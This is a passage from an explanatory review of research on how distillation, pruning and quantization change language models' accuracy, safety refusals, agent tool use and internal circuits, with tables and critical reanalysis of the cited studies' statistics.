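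All three students also scored 5 to 8 points lower on math word problems, and training on simple refusals didn't prevent this. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a comparison group on refusals from another source, so their experiment can't show how much of the decline came from this particular teacher.

The effect also varied by language. Qwen's rate of unsafe replies rose by 1.7 points in Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese, but by 6.1 points across Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, for which models have less training data. The distillation data contained no Swahili or Javanese. In those two languages, Qwen gave fewer nonsensical or irrelevant replies after training but more unsafe ones. Llama, however, became slightly safer in both.

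In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) studied students that learn a teacher's reasoning about safety rules as well as its final replies. They combined seven teachers with six students and found that larger or more capable teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. The choice of teacher also affected other skills, and one 14-billion-parameter student lost about half of its performance on general tests after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

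Students that gave an unsafe answer often gave safe answers to the same request on other attempts. Pathmanathan and Huang compared each answer with the probabilities the same student would have assigned before distillation. The unsafe answers tended to be closer to the earlier model, so they attribute these answers to behavior that distillation failed to replace.

To make use of this, they generated eight answers to each request and kept the one for which the student's internal state least resembled the earlier model's. This cut the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three sets of tests, but scores on two general tests fell by 8 and 11 percent. The improvement doesn't show where the unsafe answers come from, because distillation had trained the students to reason about safety and refuse, and answers that did so would differ most from the earlier model's whatever the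 source of the unsafe ones. Still, a developer who compares a student only with its teacher can't tell whether an unsafe answer is new or was already likely before distillation.

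## Experiments on compressed language models

Language models of several billion parameters are too expensive to train dozens of times, so most studies compare one compressed model with its original on many tests. These studies show that compression damages some abilities much more than others, and that errors the original rarely makes can become common. Their results on safety are less reliable.

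### Changed answers behind equal accuracy

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024), Dutta and colleagues compared Llama 2 and Yi chat models with versions quantized in six ways. Across seven tests, accuracy changed by 2 percent or less, but up to 13.6 percent of the answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The gentlest scheme, which stored the weights in 8 bits and left the signals between layers at 16, caused hardly any flips, so the test procedure alone can't explain the flips under the other schemes. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the share of changed answers by 43 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

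Dutta and colleagues tested pruning on fewer models and tasks. When they removed the last layers of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model one by one, its MMLU accuracy changed little at first, while flips rose almost in proportion to the number of layers removed. Pruning with Wanda produced similar results.

Gains and losses in correct answers nearly cancel, even though changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer on a four-option question has only about one chance in three of making it right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's top two options, since answers with narrow margins are easier to overturn. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's margin averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2 percent of this model's wrong answers but only 5.0 percent of its right ones.

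The effect on accuracy is

$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-a)\,w\,r - a\,c$$

Here $a$ is the parent's accuracy, $c$ is the share of its right answers that change, $w$ is the share of its wrong answers that change, and $r$ is the chance that a changed wrong answer becomes right. If the 70-billion-parameter model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, the 4-bit scheme makes 30 of those answers wrong and changes about 53 of the 400 wrong ones. If $r$ is one third, 18 of the changed wrong answers become right, and accuracy falls by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues found that $r$ is typically above a third, because the other options aren't equally likely. If $r$ is one half, accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 56 answers have switched between right and wrong.

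The balance between lost and gained answers depends on how hard the test is for the model. If the model got 900 of 1,000 questions right and the same rates applied, it would lose 45 answers and could gain at most 13, so accuracy would drop by at least 3 points. Flips are therefore hardest to detect from accuracy on tests of medium difficulty. In practice, easier tests also have fewer flips. The same 4-bit scheme flipped 8 to 16 percent of answers on MMLU but 3 to 6 percent on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense.

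Written answers varied even more. Two quantization schemes flipped 12 to 30 percent of answers on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, and 2 to 4 percent on TriviaQA, which asks for single facts.

### Which abilities suffer most

The margin account treats compression as small random noise. Heavy pruning does more than that, and its losses don't cancel. The broadest recent evidence comes from UNICOMP, in which von Rad and colleagues ran seven compression methods through more than 40 datasets. Most of the results concern two parents, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Von Rad and colleagues report retention, which is the compressed model's score as a percentage of its parent's, averaged over the tests in a category:

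| Parent and method | Knowledge | Languages and bias | Reasoning | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda (half the weights) | 84 | 68 | 40 | 73 |
| Llama, SparseGPT (half the weights) | 86 | 74 | 48 | 88 |
| Llama, Minitron-Depth | 92 | 66 | 47 | 49 |
| Llama, Minitron-Width | 95 | 65 | 61 | 45 |
| Llama, AWQ (4-bit quantization) | 100 | 96 | 87 | 100 |
| Qwen, Wanda (half the weights) | 90 | 93 | 79 | 84 |
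| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 94 | 57 | 91 |
| Qwen, AWQ (4-bit quantization) | 99 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

SparseGPT also prunes individual weights. The two Minitron models and Low-Rank Clone are distilled students derived from the parent's weights. Von Rad and colleagues conclude that compression has a "knowledge bias", meaning it preserves factual recall and damages nearly everything else. Quantization does the least damage.

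Guessing inflates some of these retention scores, because points a model would get by chance count as preserved ability. On MMLU, the Wanda-pruned Llama scores 40.6 percent and its parent 61.4, a retention of 66 percent. Subtracting the 25 points expected by chance from both scores lowers retention to 43 percent. For Minitron-Depth, which scores 60.9, retention stays near 99 percent.

The correction for chance can be applied to all six knowledge tests, four with four answer options and two with two. Guessing also inflates the reasoning score, because one of its three tests, GPQA-Diamond, is multiple choice. The parent Llama gets only 33 percent on it, so a model that guesses would retain about three quarters of that score. The next table subtracts chance from the knowledge tests and drops GPQA-Diamond from the reasoning score, which leaves two sets of math problems with written solutions.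 In the 2:4 pattern, Wanda removes two weights from every group of four.

| Parent and method | Knowledge, published → corrected | Reasoning, published → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda | 84 → 74 | 40 → 25 |
| Llama, Wanda, 2:4 pattern | 61 → 34 | 31 → 9 |
| Llama, Minitron-Depth | 92 → 85 | 47 → 29 |
| Llama, Minitron-Width | 95 → 90 | 61 → 54 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 90 → 85 | 79 → 72 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92 → 87 | 57 → 48 |

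Knowledge and reasoning are both more fragile than the published scores suggest, but the gap between them remains. Sampling error can't explain the gap for the Wanda-pruned Llama, since the 95 percent intervals for its published scores are 82 to 85 for knowledge and 32 to 48 for reasoning. The instruction scores are much less certain. They come from a single test of 300 prompts, and the interval for the same model is 52 to 94.

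The gap may reflect the format of the tests rather than a difference between knowledge and reasoning. All six knowledge tests are multiple choice, while the two math tests require written answers. He et al. found that pruned models can often pick the right option but fail when they have to write an answer, whatever the subject. UNICOMP's truthfulness tests include factual questions that the model must answer in its own words. The Wanda-pruned Llama's score on these fell from 40 to 18 percent on 100 questions from HotpotQA and from 31 to 15 percent on 100 from SQuAD. HotpotQA requires combining several facts, so it isn't a pure test of recall, but the results suggest that pruned models are better at recognizing facts than at stating them.

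The languages category also averages an exam in many languages with BBQ, an English test of social bias. Minitron-Depth retained 76 percent of its parent's score on the exam but only 56 percent on BBQ, so the published average of 66 percent overstates its loss in other languages.

Von Rad and colleagues found no consistent extra loss in languages with little training data, but here, too, subtracting chance reveals a difference. The parent Llama averages 60 percent in the ten languages with more data and 47 percent in the five with less, which include Swahili and Yoruba. Scores in the second group start closer to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so they have less room to fall. The Wanda-pruned Llama retains 57 percent of its parent's above-chance score in the first group and 30 percent in the second. All eleven pruned and distilled models show a larger loss in the second group, though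 the difference is often modest. The long-tail account would predict this, since these languages are rare in the training data. The 4-bit Llama models don't show the larger loss.

### What else could explain the losses

Von Rad and colleagues write that they used only instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, unless they say otherwise. The Minitron models don't seem to have had this training. The model card for *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth-Base* describes a base model that NVIDIA pruned from Llama-3.1-8B and distilled on 94 billion tokens, and mentions no instruction tuning. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B Width Base* is also a base model. NVIDIA (2025) later released a separate instruction-following model built on the width version.

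UNICOMP's comparison therefore probably sets an instruction-tuned parent against students that never had this training. That alone could account for the students' low instruction scores, and it makes their reasoning losses hard to interpret. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that, after further fine-tuning, Minitron-Depth solved 23.9 percent of the GSM8K problems and 15.3 percent of the problems in a programming test, about half and a third of the original's scores, respectively. The paper warns that this isn't a clean comparison, but the result suggests that missing instruction tuning explains only part of the damage.

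The loss is notable because NVIDIA trained the student only to match the parent's probabilities, ignoring the true next words (*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, 2024). NVIDIA had first cut the model from 32 layers to 16. The width-pruned version, which kept all 32 layers but made them narrower, did much better on reasoning.

The text that a pruning method uses to estimate the importance of weights also affects the result. SparseGPT and Wanda normally use ordinary web text. When von Rad and colleagues used math and science questions instead, the SparseGPT-pruned Llama's score rose from 36.9 to 55.0 percent on GSM8K and from 48.3 to 56.9 on MMLU. Part of the damage to reasoning therefore comes from the choice of text and could be avoided even with half the weights removed. However, the new sample came from the training sets of GSM8K and two of the other tests, so the gain may be smaller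 on other kinds of reasoning. For 4-bit quantization, the same change did not clearly improve reasoning and lowered some knowledge scores.

Larger models generally tolerated pruning better. Wanda cut the GSM8K score of the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, from 41 to 5 percent, but left the 32-billion-parameter model at about 72 percent. In the one exception, SparseGPT reduced the larger model's score to 0.8 percent. This collapse may have come from a fault in one pruning run, but a developer who relied on the trend would have missed it.

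Another experiment in UNICOMP is hard to reconcile with the main results. Von Rad and colleagues removed just under 10 percent of Llama's weights, all from one part of the network, such as the attention layers or the first half. Reasoning retention fell to between 10 and 21 percent, far below the 40 percent that remained after Wanda removed half of all the weights. Concentrated pruning may be especially harmful, or the settings may have differed in some other way.

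### Whether performance predicts safety

UNICOMP claims that a compressed model can become less safe even when it retains its performance. Von Rad and colleagues ranked 17 compressed models by how much overall performance they retained and by how much they retained on each of six aspects of reliability. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Retention of ethics (0.90), robustness (0.86) and truthfulness (0.73) correlated strongly with performance retention. Fairness (0.36), privacy (0.33) and safety (−0.04) showed no statistically significant correlation with it.

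Seventeen models are too few to rule out a relation. A standard 95 percent interval around −0.04 runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.5, and the interval around 0.36 runs from about −0.15 to 0.7. The true uncertainty is larger, because all 17 models come from the same two parents. The fairness score is also erratic. One of its components is 97.3 for the parent Llama and 0.1 for the 4-bit version, although the two perform almost identically on most other tests.

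The safety result has a more serious problem. The safety score averages three tests: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), refusal of plainly harmful requests, and whether the model also refuses harmless ones. Three of the compressed Qwen models have the same jailbreak score, 35.00, and three pruned Llama models all score 90.97. Thirteen of the 19 jailbreak scores also appear, to the second decimal, among the scores for harmful requests. This many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so some of the numbers may be in the wrong place. The automatic judge was also unreliable on the jailbreak test, agreeing with a human on only 8 of 13 sampled replies.

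Excluding the jailbreak test raises the correlation between performance and safety from −0.04 to 0.46, just short of the usual threshold for significance. The correlation between performance and refusal of harmful requests alone is 0.83, or 0.80 without the two Minitron models. This suggests that compressed models that lose more general ability also tend to refuse fewer harmful requests. It is still unclear how compression affects resistance to jailbreaks.

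Von Rad and colleagues' advice to test safety directly is still sound, because a correlation between rankings reveals little about the size of the harm. The Low-Rank Clone of Qwen failed to refuse 19 percent of harmful requests, compared with 9 percent for its parent, although it retained 89 percent of its parent's score for refusing them.

### Unfamiliar inputs

There is much less evidence on out-of-distribution inputs for language models than for image classifiers. UNICOMP includes three relevant tests, and the results for Llama point in different directions:

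| Version of Llama | Requests that call for tools (%) | Product reviews (%) | Medical diagnosis (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 68 | 92 | 80 |
| Wanda | 48 | 94 | 46 |
| SparseGPT | 51 | 93 | 80 |
| Minitron-Depth | 25 | 91 | 80 |
| AWQ (4-bit) | 65 | 92 | 74 |

The score on the diagnosis test fell from 80 to 46 percent. The test has only 100 cases, but this drop is too large to be noise, and SparseGPT removed just as many weights without causing it. Pruned Qwen models lost little performance overall and sometimes improved.

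The three language tests can't show whether compression does more damage on unfamiliar inputs, because they are separate tasks with no familiar versions for comparison. With ImageNet-C, by contrast, researchers can compare a pruned classifier's drop in performance on the same photographs with and without fog. The large drop on tool requests could reflect unfamiliar inputs, but it could equally reflect a general loss of ability to handle such requests.

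### Agents and tool calls

Language models increasingly work as agents, carrying out tasks in several steps by calling other software. In *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how pruning and quantization affect such work. With 4-bit quantization, models lost 1 to 3 percent on planning a workflow and using tools, but 10 to 15 percent on realistic tasks in simulated environments. Most pruning methods also kept workflow planning within 5 percent of the original, but performance on the realistic tasks generally fell much further.

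Small losses could add up over the steps of a task, as they do over the tokens of a long answer. A 3 percent loss at each of five steps makes the whole task succeed about 14 percent less often. Dong and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that compressed models had more trouble producing answers in JSON, a strict data format that software can read, than in plain text. An agent that gets the format wrong may fail even when it has chosen the right action.

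Dong and colleagues also report that distillation badly damages agents. A version of Qwen2.5-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 43.6 percent on tool use, compared with 70 percent for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, and its progress on a set of planning games fell from 33 to 1 percent. This shows how the training changed a Qwen model, but not how faithfully a student copies its teacher, because the distilled model was compared with the ordinary Qwen model and not with DeepSeek-R1, the much larger model it learned from. They suspect that DeepSeek-R1 had little skill at tool use to pass on.

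*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) examines tool-call errors in more detail. The researchers pruned four Qwen models and fine-tuned them on household commands. They gave the unpruned models the same fine-tuning, so differences come from pruning, not the extra training. For each command, they checked four parts of the resulting action. In "dim the bedroom light to 50", the operation is to set something, the device is the bedroom light, the argument is brightness, and the value is 50.

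Pruning did little harm up to a point. With 10 percent removed, seven of eight combinations of ordinary model and pruning method lost less than 0.6 percent in accuracy. A mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small subnetworks and uses only a few for each token, lost no significant accuracy when Zhang and colleagues removed 70 percent of its subnetworks.

At 50 percent pruning, the ordinary models failed most often on the details. Accuracy fell by 24.2 percent for the device, 21.1 percent for the operation, 20.7 percent for the value and 14.5 percent for the argument. Zhang and colleagues conclude that pruned models lose the specifics of a request before they lose its intent. A pruned model may still identify a request to change a light's brightness but choose the wrong lamp or level.

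Guessing may also explain part of this order. A home has only a few operations and arguments but many devices and possible values, so a model that guesses is more likely to get the operation or argument right by chance. However, a model that refuses a command gets all four parts wrong, which makes the losses look more alike than they are among the commands it attempts.

The unpruned Qwen3-4B wrongly refused 7.7 percent of the commands it could have carried out. With half the model removed, the rate rose to 56.2 percent under a method that deletes layers and 80.8 percent under one that narrows them. This is the opposite of the change in the chat students that became more willing to answer harmful requests after distillation.

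The narrowed model correctly declined 99.9 percent of impossible commands, such as dimming a lamp that doesn't exist, but it also declined about 81 percent of possible ones. The 19-point difference shows that it could still tell the two kinds of command apart to some extent. A test that used only impossible commands would have made the model look nearly perfect.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that refusing is easier than working out a precise action, so a weakened model falls back on refusal. The fine-tuning data may have contributed to this. Impossible commands make up 40 percent of the main public test set. If they were as common in the training set, refusal would have been the most frequent answer there. Fine-tuning the pruned model on fewer impossible commands would show how much of the effect comes from the data.

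### Answers that never end

A language model ends its answer by producing a special marker. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) found that pruned models often fail to produce this marker and repeat words or symbols until the software cuts them off. They tested Qwen models specialized for mathematics and programming. They removed the neurons in each feed-forward layer that were least active on the model's specialty compared with other text, then fine-tuned the pruned models with LoRA.

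| Model and share of neurons removed | Correct (%) | Never ends (%) | Correct after fine-tuning (%) | Never ends after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, 7B, none | 94.5 | 0.5 | – | – |
| Math, 7B, 20% | 85.7 | 27.5 | 88.3 | 5.4 |
| Math, 7B, 30% | 68.7 | 99.7 | 80.6 | 22.8 |
| Code, 7B, 35% | 43.3 | 13.0 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| Code, 1.5B, 35% | 6.7 | 92.0 | 31.1 | 1.5 |

An accuracy score can miss this failure completely. Siam and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model reached the right result before it started repeating itself. With 30 percent of its neurons removed, the larger math model solved 68.7 percent of the problems, but nearly all of those solutions ran on without end. In other cases the model broke down before reaching any result, which became more common as they removed more neurons.

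The first kind is easy to contain, because software can stop the model once it has given a final answer. Fine-tuning also helped, though it usually restored the ability to stop more fully than the ability to solve problems. In the smaller programming model, endless answers fell from 92 percent to 1.5 percent, but the model regained only about half of its original accuracy.

Siam and colleagues chose the neurons by measuring activity only while the model processed its prompts, which may have contributed to the problem. A neuron that matters mainly at the end of an answer would have looked useless by this measure. If that is the cause, choosing neurons by their activity over complete answers should leave more models able to stop. The rates come from one run per setting, so small differences mean little.

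### Problems with long solutions

A pruned model may fail much more often on one problem than on another, even if the original model solved both equally reliably. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, looked for such differences by having models attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times. They started with 28 programming problems that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, had solved in all 512 attempts. They split the problems in half by the length of the original model's answers, then removed 30 percent of the feed-forward layers' width without further training. The pruned model succeeded in 65.0 percent of its attempts on the problems with shorter answers and 29.9 percent on those with longer ones.

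The limit on answer length can't explain this, because the software cut off only 2 percent of the attempts in the second half, and at least 68 percent were wrong for some other reason. But each half has only 14 problems, so if success rates within each half had a standard deviation of about 35 points, the true difference could be anywhere from roughly 10 to 60 points.

Song and Zheng found a difference in the same direction in four other comparisons, again using only problems that the parent had solved every time. GLM-4.7-Flash is a second mixture-of-experts model, HumanEval+ is a programming test and Minerva is a mathematics test. The last column gives a rough estimate of the effect of length alone. It assumes that every token has the same risk of ruining an answer, with that risk inferred from the shorter half.

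| Model and test | Problems per half | Original length, shorter / longer half (tokens) | Success after pruning, shorter / longer half (%) | Longer half, expected from length alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6, HumanEval+ | 60 | 137 / 286 | 66 / 48 | 42 |
| GLM-4.7, HumanEval+ | 20 | 105 / 217 | 89 / 61 | 78 |
| Qwen3.6, Minerva | 35 | 464 / 898 | 96 / 83 | 92 |
| GLM-4.7, Minerva | 8 | 283 / 496 | 82 / 59 | 71 |

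In the largest comparison, length explains the whole difference. In the other three, results on the longer half were worse than length predicts, so those problems were probably also harder in ways that didn't show in the parent's perfect record. Song and Zheng also included problems that the parent solved only some of the time, and compared problems with similar success rates. The pattern held for programming but was much weaker for mathematics. On AIME, a mathematics competition, there was no consistent difference when problems were matched most closely.

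They also tested whether pruning makes every problem harder by the same factor. After they removed 40 percent of the feed-forward width, the Qwen model solved 63 percent of 30 AIME problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. It should have solved 92 percent if its lower success rate had been spread evenly over the problems. Even with so few problems, the 95 percent interval for the gap is 13 to 45 points. The damage was concentrated in certain problems, much as Hooker and colleagues found for images.

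Removing whole experts, the subnetworks of a mixture-of-experts model, had a milder effect. With half of them gone, the Qwen model kept 93 percent of its single-attempt accuracy on average over four tests and still solved about as many problems as before when given many attempts. With 80 percent gone, it solved 235 of the 272 Minerva problems at least once, compared with 226 for the original, gaining 23 problems and losing 14. Song and Zheng caution that grading differed somewhat between the models. Some gains and losses would also occur by chance, because a model that solves a problem once in 2,048 attempts on average will miss it in about 37 percent of batches of that size. A second batch of attempts from the unpruned model would provide the missing baseline for this chance variation.

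Such counts can also make a pruned model look more useful than it is. The original model needed 20 attempts per problem to solve 90 percent of the AIME problems it eventually solved. The model with 80 percent of its experts removed needed 1,319 attempts per problem to solve the same number, and used about 60 times as many tokens, even though its individual answers were slightly shorter.

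## Whether a compressed model reaches its answers in the same way

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons, for example when a student relies on a shortcut that its teacher doesn't use. The difference may show only on untested inputs. Researchers have therefore begun to compare how compressed models and their originals work internally. They have found large differences, though it is often unclear how much compression contributed.

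### A circuit that picks the right name

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, chooses the right name in 94.8 percent of such sentences. Earlier researchers traced this ability to a "circuit", a group of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that work together. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

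Activation patching is one way to find a circuit. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as a comparison of three runs. A researcher first runs the model on the original sentence and records the output of every head. The second run uses an altered sentence in which Paul gives the drink, so that neither Mary nor John is repeated. The third repeats the second but replaces one head's output with the recorded one. If Mary's lead over John grows, that head carries information that affects the choice. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cautions that such results need careful interpretation.

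Direct logit attribution doesn't require replacing any activations. A language model's logits are very nearly a sum of contributions from its heads and feed-forward layers, so researchers can calculate how much each part adds to Mary's logit minus John's. In GPT-2 this difference averages 2.94, and a difference of that size makes Mary about 19 times as probable as John. The name movers add 3.58, and a group of heads that works against them subtracts 2.09. The heads that detect the repetition add almost nothing directly because they act through the name movers, so direct attribution misses their role, which patching can reveal.

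### What pruning does to the circuit

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2. They removed 30, 50 or 70 percent of either the attention heads or the feed-forward neurons, choosing them by the size of their weights or at random. The table shows six of these versions. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

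| Version | Right name (%) | Mary's lead over John | Name movers' contribution (% of original) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8 | 2.94 | 100 | 11.5 |
| 30% of heads, by size | 51.4 | 0.20 | 9.2 | 23.4 |
| 50% of heads, by size | 45.7 | −0.20 | 0 | 41.2 |
| 30% of heads, random | 36.4 | −0.71 | −8.9 | 140.1 |
| 30% of neurons, by size | 17.7 | −2.48 | −30.8 | 74.6 |
| 30% of neurons, random | 35.6 | −0.90 | −8.5 | 102.1 |
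| 70% of neurons, by size | 42.2 | −0.69 | −4.4 | 18,934 |

Pruning half of the heads by size removed the name movers, and the model did about as well as guessing between the two names. Pruning 30 percent of the neurons by size left all 26 heads in place, but the name movers now attended more to the wrong name, "John", than to "Mary". One of them gave 65 percent of its attention to "John" and 5 percent to "Mary". The model chose the right name only 17.7 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

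Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that ordinary evaluations can miss such a reversal. The reversed model had lower perplexity than the one that lost random heads, even though it chose the right name half as often. But measuring accuracy on the task itself reveals the reversal without any internal analysis, and the more than sixfold rise in perplexity was also a warning. Even the mildest of the twelve versions had twice the original's perplexity, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can appear intact while its circuits are damaged.

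The cause of the reversal is uncertain. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that the missing neurons had supplied the heads with necessary information about names and positions. They write in their methods section that they removed the neurons with the smallest weights, but in their explanation they refer to the largest. If they removed the largest, the result is weak evidence about normal pruning, which removes the smallest. They also ranked the neurons of all layers together, which may have removed nearly all the neurons from some layers, while random pruning removed the same share from each.

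Patching showed severe damage to the pathway into the name movers from the heads that suppress the repeated name. Without that suppression, the name movers may just copy the name that occurs most often, which could also explain the reversal.

The experiment used one small model and one random seed, and retraining might have repaired the damage. A second task shows how much the result depends on the ability tested. In "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the correct continuation is a number above 32, and GPT-2 gets 94.0 percent of such sentences right. Removing 30 percent of the attention heads by size lowered this to 66.1 percent, and removing the same share of neurons by size lowered it to 0.2 percent. Feed-forward layers perform most of the computation for this task, so removing their neurons does more damage.

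### Circuits in distilled students

DistilGPT-2 is a six-layer student of the twelve-layer GPT-2. In *What Survives Distillation?* (2026), Faumi and Sumanathilaka found that it chose the right name in only 35.2 percent of sentences but got 87.3 percent of year comparisons right. They propose that an ability survives distillation if its steps fit within the student's six layers, but two abilities in one student are too few to establish that rule.

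Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, also found that DistilGPT-2 fails to choose the right name but can continue sequences of numbers. Their results suggest a different account of what survived, in which the student inherited heads from its teacher. DistilGPT-2 began training with copies of every other GPT-2 layer. For the number task, Haskins and Adams matched three heads in the student with three in the teacher, and both heads in each pair have the same position within their layers. Each layer has twelve heads in an arbitrary order, so this would be an unlikely coincidence if the student had learned them from scratch.

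One of these pairs, head 1 of the student's layer 4 and head 1 of the teacher's layer 9, is also the pair that Faumi and Sumanathilaka matched for comparing years. They say the student moved this computation to an earlier layer, but the student probably started with a copy of the teacher's head. If so, it also started with copies of two name movers from the same teacher layer. A lack of suitable heads would then not explain its failure with names, though it may have lost the earlier heads that the name movers need.

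Students may also depend more on single components. When Haskins and Adams disabled the attention head that detects numbers, the right answer's lead shrank by 88 percent in DistilGPT-2 and 33 percent in GPT-2. They found a similar but smaller difference between Llama-3.1-8B and its pruned and distilled student, Minitron-Depth. Disabling one component at a time reduced the lead by an average of 2.20 percent in the student and 0.84 percent in the parent.

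Much of that gap could come from size alone. The student has half as many layers, so each component would have about twice the effect even if the work were spread just as evenly. Doubling the parent's figure gives 1.68 percent, which lies within the student's 95 percent interval of 1.58 to 2.93. The components with the largest effects give somewhat better evidence of concentration. Disabling any one of eight components removes at least 20 percent of the student's lead, while only two components have that large an effect in the parent.

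Haskins and Adams also propose an alignment score, which is high when matched components have similar activity and similar importance. Llama and its student score 0.98 on number sequences and on factual questions. But GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.92 on the sentences about Mary and John, even though the student can't complete them. GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which learned from a different teacher, still score 0.77 on number sequences. A high score therefore doesn't show that a student has kept an ability. Minitron-Depth lost about half of its parent's reasoning score in von Rad and colleagues' tests, so results from two simple tasks may be too favorable.

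### Features in pruned and distilled models

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so researchers also use sparse autoencoders to compare models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to represent a model's internal signals as combinations of a few entries, called features, from a large dictionary. Some features correspond to recognizable concepts.

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained autoencoders on three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and on pruned versions of them. After the pruning method Wanda removed 30 percent of the weights of Gemma 3 1B, 67 percent of the original model's features had a close match in the pruned model. Rare features seemed to survive best. When pruning by weight size removed 30 percent of the weights, 76 percent of the rarest fifth of features survived, but only 15 percent of the most frequent fifth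 did. This seems to contradict the long-tail account, in which rare cases are harmed most.

The matches may be due more to the autoencoders' shared starting weights than to similarity between the models. When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random seeds, at most 4 percent of the features matched. Their comparisons of parents with pruned models used the same seed for both, so the two autoencoders started from the same random weights. Features that barely changed during training would match regardless of how pruning had affected the model, and rare features get the fewest updates. Training an autoencoder from that seed on an unrelated model of the same width would show how much of the matching comes from the shared starting weights.

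The survival of features is also a poor indicator of whether the model still works. Gemma's perplexity rose from 64 to 822 in the version that kept 67 percent of its features. Deleting a surviving feature changed the models' outputs about as much as deleting one that had no match.

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning one dictionary for both models. Using one, *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students with up to 14 billion parameters had features for self-correction that the same models lacked before distillation. It didn't compare the students with their teacher, so it shows what distillation added but not whether the students reason like the teacher. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) warns that one way of training crosscoders can make shared features look unique to one model.

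### Comparing explanations

Attribution methods estimate which parts of an input influenced an answer. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a simple formula to the resulting changes in probability. SHAP averages what each word adds across many combinations of the other words.

Rai, Shelke and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Models are NOT Trust-equivalent to Their Large Counterparts*, used both methods to compare BERT-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, with four smaller BERT models. They call two models trust-equivalent if the models base their answers on the same words and their confidence is equally reliable. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other was to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. For one pair of questions, about the safety of PayPal and about being cheated, all five models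 correctly answered "not duplicate". LIME's top three words were "How", "directly" and "debit" for BERT-base, and "compared", "card" and "cheated" for BERT-Mini.

These are the results for the first task. The overlap is the number of words in both models' top ten divided by the number in either:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Overlap with BERT-base (LIME) | Calibration error (points) | Answers with over 90% confidence (%) |
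|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.1 | – | 5.7 | 88.0 |
| Distil-BERT | 88.0 | 0.62 | 6.5 | 83.9 |
| BERT-Medium | 88.2 | 0.67 | 4.7 | 79.0 |
| BERT-Mini | 85.1 | 0.64 | 2.4 | 63.9 |
| BERT-Tiny | 79.9 | 0.61 | 1.8 | 44.2 |

The highest overlap with BERT-base, 0.67, means that the models share about eight of their top ten words, since two lists of ten that share eight contain twelve distinct words between them, and 8/12 is 0.67. Rai and colleagues read this score as meaning that a third of the important words differ, which suggests only six or seven shared words. At the lowest overlap with BERT-base, 0.37 for BERT-Tiny with SHAP on the question pairs, the models share between five and six. If an input has 20 words, two random lists of ten would share five on average.

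Without a retraining baseline, it is unclear whether eight is low. *Agree to Disagree* (2021) found that networks with the same architecture can produce different explanations when trained with a different seed or data order. SHAP's random sampling adds to the disagreement, and in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) it sometimes contributed more than retraining did. Distil-BERT started from half of BERT-base's layers and learned from its outputs, yet its LIME overlap with BERT-base (0.62) was no higher than its overlap with BERT-Medium (0.63). All five models also learned the two tasks separately. The differences may therefore be no larger than those between two full-size copies of BERT-base trained separately.

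*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) found that models with identical predictions can have substantially different attributions.

Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, extended such comparisons to five language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They removed up to 16 attention layers and tested whether the words that LIME and SHAP ranked highest mattered to the models' predictions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, hiding LIME's top words lowered Llama-2's confidence by 28 percentage points on average. After they removed eight layers, the drop was only 11 points, although accuracy had barely changed (from 77.7 to 76.5 percent).

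However, this measure is unstable. On the same questions, removing one layer from Llama-3 cut the effect from 38 to 9 points, but removing four left it at 34, while accuracy stayed at 82 percent. A general loss of confidence can also shrink the effect, even if the model still uses the same words.

### Confidence

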